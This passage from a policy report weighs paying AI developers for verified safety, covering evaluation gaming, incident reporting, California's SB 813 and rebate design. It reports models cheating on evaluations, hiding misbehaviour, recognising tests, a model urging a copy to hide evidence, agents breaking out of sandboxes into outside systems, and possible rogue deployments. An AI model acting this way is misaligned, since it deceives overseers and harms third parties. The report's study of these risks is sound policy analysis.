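A payer could also reward a finding that a model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out AI research without people. If the finding is right, the model can't cause harm that way, so the link to safety is very strong. But assessors can only report that they tried and failed to bring out the ability, and they might have succeeded with more time, better tools or help from the developer.

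An outside measurement can depend heavily on the assessor's own choices, as METR (2026) showed in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks of different lengths. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

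| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The finding that a payer would want to buy thus rested partly on the developer's own evidence. METR's earlier estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon had a narrower range, from 75 to 350 minutes, with a central figure of 2 hours 42 minutes.

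If a government paid developers for models with a time horizon below 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify under METR's usual method but not under the other two. Under the usual method, a model that is caught cheating on a task it could have solved honestly gets a lower score and looks less capable. A developer paid for low scores would therefore gain if its model cheated more and the assessors noticed. The developer would also gain from leaving a skill hard to bring out, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to investigate deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

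Developers also argue in writing that a danger is absent. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report addressed the danger that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey about use of the model that had too small a sample and badly framed questions. A poorly supported conclusion can still be true, but a payer needs adequate support because it is paying for proof.

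A test like this might cost about as much as an AAL-1 audit, but tasks that take a skilled person weeks are expensive to write and run. The larger problem is that the money would go mainly to companies whose models were not dangerous yet, because a developer would hardly weaken a product that earns billions of dollars to collect \$10 million.

### The model's own conduct

The fourth result is how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Assessors look for deception, cheating and actions beyond what the user allowed. In its study of the four companies, METR asked whether the AI agents they used internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' attempts to find and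 stop it. This is close to the harm people fear, but it is a judgement, and a second team might disagree.

Models that recognise a test make this kind of assessment much harder. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). According to a machine-written summary on Pulse Augur, METR was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the tests of its alignment.

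Suppose a model breaks the rules in 20 percent of ordinary tasks. It recognises 80 percent of the tests and then breaks the rules only 1 percent of the time. Assessors will measure

$$0.2 \times 20\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 4.8\%$$

and a payer that demanded less than 5 percent would pay. If the next version recognises 95 percent of the tests, its measured rate falls to about 2 percent, though it behaves at work exactly as before. The developer need not have intended this. Models get better at many things at once, and spotting a test is one of them.

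GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, concealed misbehaviour and, in incidents that OpenAI reported, tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared all this, because the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. METR might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because such a model could have learned to evade detection. Paying developers for few findings would then backfire in the way injury bonuses may. Developers would have less reason to look for misbehaviour, and training against whatever the monitors caught could teach a model to hide it.

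*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A larger model would score better on such a benchmark even if its developer had done no safety work. A government that paid for higher scores would therefore be subsidising larger models unless it first corrected for capability, as energy programmes correct for the weather.

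Tests can still influence a developer that takes them seriously. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in its own tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI received no reward for this decision, and the public learned of it from the press. A scheme that paid for passed assessments would not have rewarded it either, though it is the kind of decision a government should want. Paying for shelved models would be worse, since a company could train models in order to shelve them. A company can also still use a model that it keeps from the public, and METR's study of rogue deployments was about models in internal use.

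A credible finding on conduct requires reading records from inside the company, so it would probably cost what an AAL-2 audit costs or more.

### The incident record

Of the five results, only a company's incidents are harms or near misses that actually happened. Several occurred in 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's models reached the open internet from test environments that the company had believed were sealed, and got into the systems of outside organisations. METR documented the first case with Redwood Research and began investigating the second.

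These events also undermine the other measures. Agents that escape the test environment to find the answers make their scores meaningless, and the tests exposed third parties to an attack. If a government rewarded developers for running more tests of dangerous capabilities, it would have to give equal attention to how those tests are contained.

The records also depend on somebody noticing the incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The search that followed turned up another case, in which an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was asked to research medical spending and broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The dates come from documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's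 Medicare breach*.

| 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

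OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. A payer that checked the company's incident log at the end of July would have found nothing about Medicare and might have paid for a quarter without incidents. OpenAI found the incident only by going back through billions of test and training runs. A company that looked less carefully would have had a better record, just as hospitals with better security systems may report more breaches because they detect more of them.

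OpenAI was responsible for the delay after discovery. It told ITPro that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned to report even partial information and would support mandatory reporting (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Some days also passed on the government's side, where the agency found the email in a daily inbox check almost 36 hours after it arrived and first rated the incident as low impact.

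A payer could reward prompt reports instead of a clean record. In this case, it would have measured the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September. But the developer decides when it has discovered something, and could delay that date by leaving an alert unread. An outside assessor would have to see the raw alerts and their dates. That requires continuous access like AAL-3, which costs several million dollars a year, unless the law already requires reports, as California's does for some incidents.

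The government that receives the reports may not want them published either. In September, an Australian official planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to make anything public without mutual agreement. If the body that pays for good safety records could also be embarrassed by poor results, someone independent of both that body and the developer should keep the records.

### Tests that nobody announces

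A developer can prepare for an announced test, as the guards at Y-12 could. Short-notice inspections, which Brundage and colleagues include at AAL-4, are a fairly simple way to surprise the company, but the model can still detect that it is being tested.

Assessors can avoid alerting a model that it is being tested by examining work it has already done. They can draw a random sample from the records of its ordinary tasks and look for deception or broken rules. But if a model does something seriously wrong only once in 100,000 sessions, assessors need to read about 300,000 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. They would have to use other AI models for most of the reading, and those can be fooled too. Training records are less useful than records of real work, because a training task may look like a test to the model.

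### Assessors inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require METR to remove details in narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

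METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The terms had changed quickly. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

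OpenAI's version of employee-level access is more limited than Anthropic's. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge. But the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are short pilots, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo sends six people for four months, and Transluce's engagement lasts six weeks. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

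Access to staff helps only if staff are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. Whoever is right, the remaining employees will probably be more careful about what they say.

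An embedded assessor is not necessarily independent. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The two companies also already ran a joint business group, Tom's Guide notes, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the laboratory. METR is in a better position to be frank, having raised commitments of around \$71 million in six months, but it is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. Even a small team can find many flaws, since one person working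 for three weeks found several new ones in Anthropic's monitoring, but it can't certify that none remain.

### Looking at internal use, and looking again after release

Testing the public product would not have revealed two of the worst surprises of 2026. Contractors used Anthropic's models without the biological-weapon filters, and an internal agent broke into the Medicare portal. To find such gaps, an assessor can ask for a list of every route by which people and software reach the developer's models, then test the filters and permissions on randomly chosen routes. The list may be incomplete, so the assessor also needs something to check it against. AAL-2 auditors would see records of how the company divided its computing power, and any large use of chips that didn't match the list would raise questions. At AAL-3, they could confirm that the company had reported every training run above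 an agreed size.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents its study of the four companies as a model for this. The study examined each company instead of a single product, and METR intends to repeat such studies periodically, whether or not the company is releasing anything. That schedule suits a payer because a developer can't choose to be assessed when it looks best. Repeated studies also show changes over time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low in February to low in August.

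After release, the assessor has to confirm that customers are using the model that passed. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures, the patterns in a model's output that distinguish one version from another. They also want an audit's conclusion to lapse automatically when a key assumption behind it no longer holds, for example because the developer loosened a filter or gave the model a new tool. Developers often update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risk. If a developer changes its model every month and an audit takes six weeks, the audited version will be replaced before the audit ends. The payer could require automatic monitoring between audits, or pay only for the weeks in which the developer ran the version that passed.

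## California's audit law and other proposals to reward verified AI safety

A government can reward a developer for passing an assessment without paying it, by promising it better treatment in court if someone later sues over harm its AI caused. California's legislature considered a strong promise of this kind in 2025, but the law it passed in 2026, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), contains a much weaker one.

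### From a defence to a piece of evidence

Senator Jerry McNerney originally proposed that private organisations approved by California's attorney general certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the March 2025 version, a certificate would have been an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything else. A developer sued over an injury would have won by showing its model was certified at the time, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

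LegiPlex's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, a bill-tracking service's summary, describes a milder reward, a "legal presumption of reasonable care". This version probably comes from a later draft, since the committee approved the bill only with amendments. The court would assume that the developer was careful until the plaintiff showed otherwise. Plaintiffs already have to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the presumption would mainly have required them to bring stronger evidence.

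Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), proof that an auditor followed one of the standards the law recognises is relevant in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but does not settle it. A law-firm summary on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests courts may count an audit in a company's favour.

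To compare the three versions, suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing \$500 million of harm and would normally lose half of the resulting lawsuits, so it expects to pay \$5 million a year. Nobody knows how much a presumption or a "relevant" audit would help in court, so the second and third rows are guesses. The last column shows what the developer would save by taking a further precaution that halves the chance of harm.

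| Protection | Chance of losing the lawsuit | Value of the protection per year | Saving from the further precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | | \$2.5 million |
| Audit is relevant evidence (2026 law) | 45% | \$0.5 million | \$2.25 million |
| Presumption of care | 30% | \$2 million | \$1.5 million |
| Complete defence (March 2025) | 0% | \$5 million | Nothing |

If the precaution costs \$2 million a year, the developer takes it under the 2026 law but not under either of the stronger protections. The stronger protections give the developer more reason to get certified but less reason to do anything beyond what the certifier requires. On these guesses, the 2026 protection is worth about the price of the cheapest kind of outside audit. Liability does little to deter a developer from risking a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, so protection from that liability is a weak reward.

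The law also rewards having an audit more than doing well in it, because the enacted wording covers whether an audit took place and doesn't mention the result. A developer that did badly could still tell the court that it had hired an auditor, although the plaintiff would then want to show the jury what the auditor found.

### Who objected

The opponents in 2025 included the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue businesses. Committee staff also objected that immunity from lawsuits gives people less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. Unlike a tax credit, which spreads the cost of a reward across all taxpayers, a legal shield puts that cost on the people who are hurt.

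Staff also doubted the certifiers. The attorney general had to judge whether each one was independent of the AI industry, but the bill set no threshold, and the certifiers were to audit their own independence. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, told staff that it was one of only a handful of bodies likely to qualify. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's approval if a model it had certified caused significant harm, which gave certifiers a reason to be strict. For rare disasters, however, withdrawal would come too late to influence most certificates.

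The bill stalled in May 2025. In January 2026 McNerney revived it with a new state commission on AI standards, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). A later draft, analysed in the California Assembly's *SB 813*, provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard" and for compliance with state law. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the state's power to write such standards. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the change. It prefers tools that companies run themselves, such as impact assessments, to third-party audits.

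According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Senate passed the January version of the bill by 31 votes to 7 and accepted the final version by 39 to 0. By then the bill required nothing of developers, and the law states that nobody needs an audit to develop or deploy an AI system in California.

### Rules for the auditors

Most of what remains in SB 813 concerns auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations. The status is voluntary, and the agency can suspend or end it for reasons such as a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

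The company under assessment may pay a designated auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out paying extra for a favorable result, but it would not have stopped the lenient audits in Gujarat, where a factory could replace an auditor it disliked. Read literally, the rule would also prevent an auditor from accepting a bonus for each flaw that a second team could reproduce, which is one of the better ways to reward thorough auditing.

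A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, covers everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. According to Mondaq, from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering with the agency. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or have a financial or business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic looks like the kind of interest that might disqualify an auditor, though the rule probably wouldn't cover an evaluation that no state law calls for.

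Each report must describe the audit's scope and limits, any shortcomings and how to fix them, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years. A developer that pays for an audit and ignores the findings creates evidence for a future plaintiff. This gives it a reason to fix the problems, but also to avoid a thorough audit or skip audits altogether.

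Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest. Neither law takes the choice of auditor away from the company, which was the first change the Gujarat experiment made.

### The September order and the November report

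On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out faster. Its deadline for publishing the criteria for verification organisations moved from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The auditor registry is due by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Mondaq's summary gives both 1 December and 1 May for the registry.

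The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, including auditors stationed inside frontier companies and a tested way to shut a model down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that some of these measures were in a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. He changed his position after break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026.

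The recommendations appeared in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates to 16 November. The governor's office released the report two days later. It calls for binding state standards, continuous checks by licensed auditors, and a power to order an immediate shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also proposes letting the state cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

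The report goes further than the two laws by asking the state to consider assigning auditors to companies itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR employee Rif Saurous had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they will be invited back. Auditors would also have to give regulators their findings unredacted. The proposals do not seem to include repeat tests of the auditors' work, which exposed false reports in the Gujarat system.

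The report also suggests a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. This could work against the rest of the plan by discouraging thorough audits. A 10 percent surcharge would add \$100,000 to a \$1 million audit and \$30,000 to a \$300,000 one, so a developer with any say over the depth of its audit would have another reason to choose the shallower one. Basing the charge on the developer's computing power or revenue would avoid this.

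None of these recommendations offers developers money. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary by Wiblin, strongly supports a plan in which the reward for passing is permission to continue. Companies would have to prove that they comply, and a court could stop a company from developing its models further until it did. This resembles the penalty in Jensen's race model. The plan depends on having enough auditors, and Wiblin says too few are qualified to examine every laboratory in depth.

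The legislature returns on 7 December 2026. Wiblin notes that a law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has backed standards, independent checks, incident reports and the shutdown power, but did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report.

### A discount for customers

No country appears to give companies a tax incentive for passing an AI audit, though RAND has asked forecasters about the idea. The closest detailed American proposal would pay the company's customers instead. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit" for people and businesses that subscribe to certified AI services. A business choosing between two suppliers might find that only one comes with a tax credit of, say, 10 percent on each token, the small unit of text AI companies charge for.

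Arbel takes the idea from American tax breaks for efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products to qualify. The AI credit would likewise reach developers outside the United States if they sold there. But most of the properties Arbel wants to certify are much harder to test than a refrigerator's electricity use, which a laboratory can measure.

| Property that Arbel lists | Could an assessor check it now? |
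|---|---|
| Resistance to hostile inputs | Fairly well, by attacking the system |
| Safeguards against autonomous misuse | Partly, by testing filters and permissions |
| Resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims | Poorly, because the model may recognise the test |
| Interpretability, meaning that people can follow the model's reasoning | Poorly, because there is no agreed test |

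Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year, which makes it harder for developers to build a filter around a known test. The article doesn't name a certifier for this credit. The choice matters because a developer whose customers could all lose a 10 percent discount would put heavy pressure on whoever issued the certificate.

The credit could also be expensive. If a certified developer sells \$5 billion of services a year to customers who can claim the credit, the government pays \$500 million a year, although a single payment of slightly over \$200 million closed the gap in the race between two developers. If every supplier is certified, none has a price advantage, but the government still pays for all of them. It would then be subsidising AI use in general, and in a crowded field the extra revenue could make the race more dangerous.

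The credit would also be awkward to take back if a certificate turned out to be false, because the money would be spread among thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong. The government could stop the credit from then on, or it could make the developer repay what its customers had received, which Arbel doesn't discuss. Customers who owe no tax, such as unprofitable start-ups, would get nothing from an ordinary credit.

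Arbel answers the gaming objection mainly for the separate tax credit on developers' safety spending. Arbel argues that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational. But companies can engage in safety-washing without an elaborate scheme.

### Preference in government purchasing

Arbel's "AI Safety Charter" would give priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and easier compliance to developers that lead on safety. The purchasing priority would be a way for the government to pay for safety. For example, if an agency discounted certified bids by 10 percent when comparing offers, a certified supplier asking \$10 million would beat an uncertified one asking \$9.5 million, and the agency would pay \$500,000 more to buy from the certified supplier. Arbel doesn't specify who would decide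 which developers qualify, and an agency that badly wanted the most capable model might press for an exception.

California took a step in this direction in March 2026, when Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to explore stronger purchasing standards. AI companies would have to demonstrate responsible privacy and security policies, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird says two departments were to recommend new certifications for state contracts, and most of the order's work was due within 120 days. Britain already does something similar with Cyber Essentials.

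### Milestones, medals and rankings

The German economic research institute ZEW proposed in December 2024 that governments set payments in advance for reaching safety milestones, like the \$10 million payment for a working filter in the earlier example. The payer has to choose the test before it knows how developers will try to pass it, so the scheme's value depends on how good the test is.

ZEW considered a public ranking of chatbots fairly hard to game. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known such ranking, visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same question and choose the better one. Thousands of people supply new questions, so a developer can't memorise the test. But Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released its Llama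 4 models.

Even if all 27 versions were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A payer could prevent this by counting every version a developer enters, or by testing the winner again and using only the second score. A deeper problem is that visitors vote for the answers they prefer, which aren't necessarily safe.

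Arbel also proposes a presidential medal for safety research and a public safety leaderboard, on the grounds that tax credits can be gamed but prestige "cannot be reliably fabricated". Chatbot Arena is a counterexample, since a high ranking there brought prestige and companies still found a way to improve their odds through private trials. An official safety leaderboard could forbid such trials, but developers would have just as much reason to look for another way to raise their rankings.

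Another of Arbel's examples is OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, whose members get a flag to fly at their worksite and have injury rates about 50 percent below their industry's average. But employers qualify partly by having low recorded injury rates, so the gap doesn't show that the flag improved safety.

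## What the cases share, where they differ, and a worked rebate

The cases from other fields are the best guide to how a payment for AI safety would work.

| Case | What earned the reward | Who measured it | Baseline | Time before a failure showed | Gaming found | Could the payer take the money back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered energy savings | Energy not used | A meter, plus an analyst's estimate | Past use, sometimes compared with untreated homes | About a year | Padded baselines, sales of savings that would have happened anyway | Yes, but little from a bankrupt seller |
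| Air-sealing bonuses in Illinois | A tighter house | An inspector with a fan | A target | The same day | None reported | Inspectors could call crews back |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Readings within the limit, which avoided penalties | An auditor the plant chose and paid | None, only a legal limit | Days, once somebody repeated the reading | False readings just under the limit | There was no payment |
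| Cyber Essentials | Five controls, for the right to bid on contracts | The company, or an assessor for Plus | None | Months or years, if anyone noticed | Adoption in form only (suspected) | No, but the certificate lapses after a year |
| Injury bonuses | Few recorded injuries | The workers and managers who earned the bonus | A target rate | Days for a sprain, years for an explosion | Underreporting (weak evidence) | Only before payment |
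| Weapons-site fees | Good grades and no serious failure | Federal officials, partly from contractors' own reports | None | Months or years | Guards saw test material in advance | Yes, up to the year's fee |
| Carbon storage | Tonnes kept underground | The site's operator | None | Possibly decades | Credits claimed without the required plan | Yes, for three years |
| Nuclear plant grades | Good grades, for lower premiums | Inspectors from the industry's own institute | Fixed grades | Decades for a meltdown | None proven | No, but premiums can rise |

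Paying for results worked best in Illinois, where the result was physical, came up on every job, and could be measured again by someone the contractor did not pay. Each of the weaker cases lacked at least one of these features. Injuries are physical and frequent, but the people who earned the bonus counted them. Stored carbon dioxide is physical, but the operator calculates the amount. Nuclear inspectors do not depend on any single plant for their income, but meltdowns are too rare to be used to check their grades. In the energy programmes the meter was reliable, and most of the cheating involved the baseline, which nobody can measure. The pattern rests on a few cases that differ in many other ways, and only Illinois and Gujarat had a randomised trial.

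### A good instrument on a known schedule

A recipient can game even an accurate instrument if it knows when measurements will be taken. The EPA lets many sites measure soot and dust in the air on only one day in six, and it publishes the dates before each year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on measured and unmeasured days. Pollution around these sites was 1.6 percent lower on measured days, and over 7 percent lower when the county had recently come close to the legal limit. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured every day.

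Cities could lower their pollution readings without falsifying them by timing the public warnings that ask residents to pollute less. They were 10 percent more likely to issue a warning on a day when the monitors were running. Measuring every day would have removed this opportunity, but it cost about \$41,000 a year per site instead of \$21,000.

Some monitors also seem to have been shut down strategically. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of these apparent shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. The Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from American power plants, has a rule to deter this. If a plant's data have too many gaps, the EPA fills them with the highest recent reading, according to an interview in Resources, an environmental policy magazine. A payer could likewise count a week missing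 from an AI developer's logs as a repeat of the developer's worst recent week.

### Where AI safety falls

A filter test is nearly as repeatable as a meter reading, and attacks on filters happen often enough to be counted, but weight theft and catastrophes are too rare for that.

Assessors are less independent in AI than in the other cases, because developers still choose them. The baseline is also a weak point, so a payer would have to use a fixed pass mark and accept some free riders. A failure could show up within a day, as with a broken filter, or never. Recovering money might be easier than in the energy cases while the largest developers are earning billions, but a small developer could go bankrupt as easily as American Efficient did.

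According to *The Conceptual Basis of Payment by Results*, a paper on the UK government's website, a scheme that includes checks is an outcome payment only if the recipient also bears the risk of failure. A reward for having an audit done, whatever the auditor finds, would not qualify.

### A rebate of \$100 million

Suppose a government pays a developer \$100 million for passing an assessment of its safeguards. Real safeguards cost \$30 million and pass 95 percent of the time, so the developer gains \$65 million on average. It could instead prepare only for the test, for example by training its filter on the assessors' favourite attacks. This costs \$10 million and passes 90 percent of the time, for an average gain of \$80 million. A developer that cares only about money will therefore prepare only for the test.

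These numbers are invented, but Volkswagen did much the same with a real rebate. In 2009, Americans who bought certain diesel Jettas could claim a \$1,300 tax credit because the cars had officially met emissions standards. The cars' software used steering, speed and air pressure to detect laboratory tests. On the road it disabled some of the pollution controls, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the permitted level, according to the EPA. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. taxpayers duped into shelling out \$51 million in green subsidies* (2015) bases its estimate on sales of about 39,500 cars eligible for the credit. The money went to the buyers, as it would under the customer credit that Arbel proposes. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the trick, so a re-test needs to resemble ordinary use more than it resembles the original test.

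Now suppose that assessors re-test the safeguards without warning, and that the government recovers the whole \$100 million from any developer they catch. If they catch half of the developers that only prepared, the average gain from preparing falls to \$35 million. For a detection rate $d$, preparing and building real safeguards pay equally well when

$$90(1-d) - 10 = 65 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

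The last column of the table gives the rebate above which real safeguards are the better choice.

| Share of test-only developers caught | Their average gain from \$100 million | Rebate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$80 million | \$400 million |
| 10% | \$71 million | \$143 million |
| 16.7% | \$65 million | \$100 million |
| 25% | \$57.5 million | \$73 million |
| 50% | \$35 million | \$40 million |

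Without re-tests, spending the extra \$20 million on real work raises the chance of passing by only 5 percentage points, so the rebate has to be very large to make that work worthwhile. Re-tests that catch half of the undeserved passes cut the required rebate by a factor of ten, and the savings would pay for many assessors.

The break-even rate rises if the re-tests make mistakes. If they wrongly fail 5 percent of real safeguards, they have to catch about 22 percent of the ones that aren't real. The rate also rises if the government can't recover all the money. If it gets back only a third of what it is owed, the re-tests have to catch half of the safeguards that aren't real.

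### How to catch one in six

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of the 20 controls at a company that holds personal data, and who notices a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a particular faulty control is $0.8 \times 8/20$, or 32 percent, in one audit and $1 - 0.68^3$, or about 69 percent, over three yearly audits. Either probability would be enough for the rebate.

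The three-year figure assumes that each audit is an independent chance to detect the fault. Suppose the fault is in how the model behaves, and the model recognises four out of five tests and behaves well in them. The chance of detection then falls to about 6 percent in one audit and 18 percent over three. Eighteen percent is barely above the break-even rate, and is too low if the re-tests sometimes fail good developers.

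Audit dates need to be secret as well as irregular. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports its results 12 times, with an auditor checking four of the reports. If the company knows which four, it can report truthfully in those and add 5 points in the other eight without the auditor finding a discrepancy. When the auditor drew the dates at random and kept them secret, the company could no longer avoid detection this way. The simulation doesn't model payoffs, so it shows what a company could do but not how many would.

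Burnat and Davidson also consider a company that supplies less evidence when its results are poor. Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks 90 percent of attacks when it blocks 85 percent. With 1,000 attacks, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the 5-point exaggeration is detectable. With 100 attacks, the margin is almost 6 points, and the claim passes. The payer should therefore decide how many attacks to run.

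The assessors also need a reason to look hard. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private regulators of AI. It can pay a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or pay all of them and withdraw the money from any that missed wrongdoing. Bounties favour regulators with good detection tools, but the payments stop once companies behave well, and a regulator without income may have closed by the time a company misbehaves again. The second method avoids this, but the government must find the wrongdoing that regulators missed, for example by back-checking them as the researchers did in Gujarat.

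### Money held back and prompt reports

The government could also hold back part of the rebate, as a payer could with contractors' fees. Suppose it pays \$40 million when the developer passes and holds \$60 million for five years, with enough interest to make up for the wait. The delay also gives the re-tests more time to catch test-only developers. If each one has an independent 13 percent chance of being caught each year, the re-tests would catch about half of them within five years.

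A developer that only prepared now expects to lose half of the \$60 million, so its average gain is $0.9 \times (100-30) - 10$, or \$53 million. Real safeguards still bring \$65 million. The scheme works even if the government never recovers any of the first \$40 million. At the same detection rate, the government could hold back as little as \$33 million. But if it paid no interest and the developer discounted future money at 10 percent a year, it would have to hold back about \$58 million, because a loss five years away matters less to the developer.

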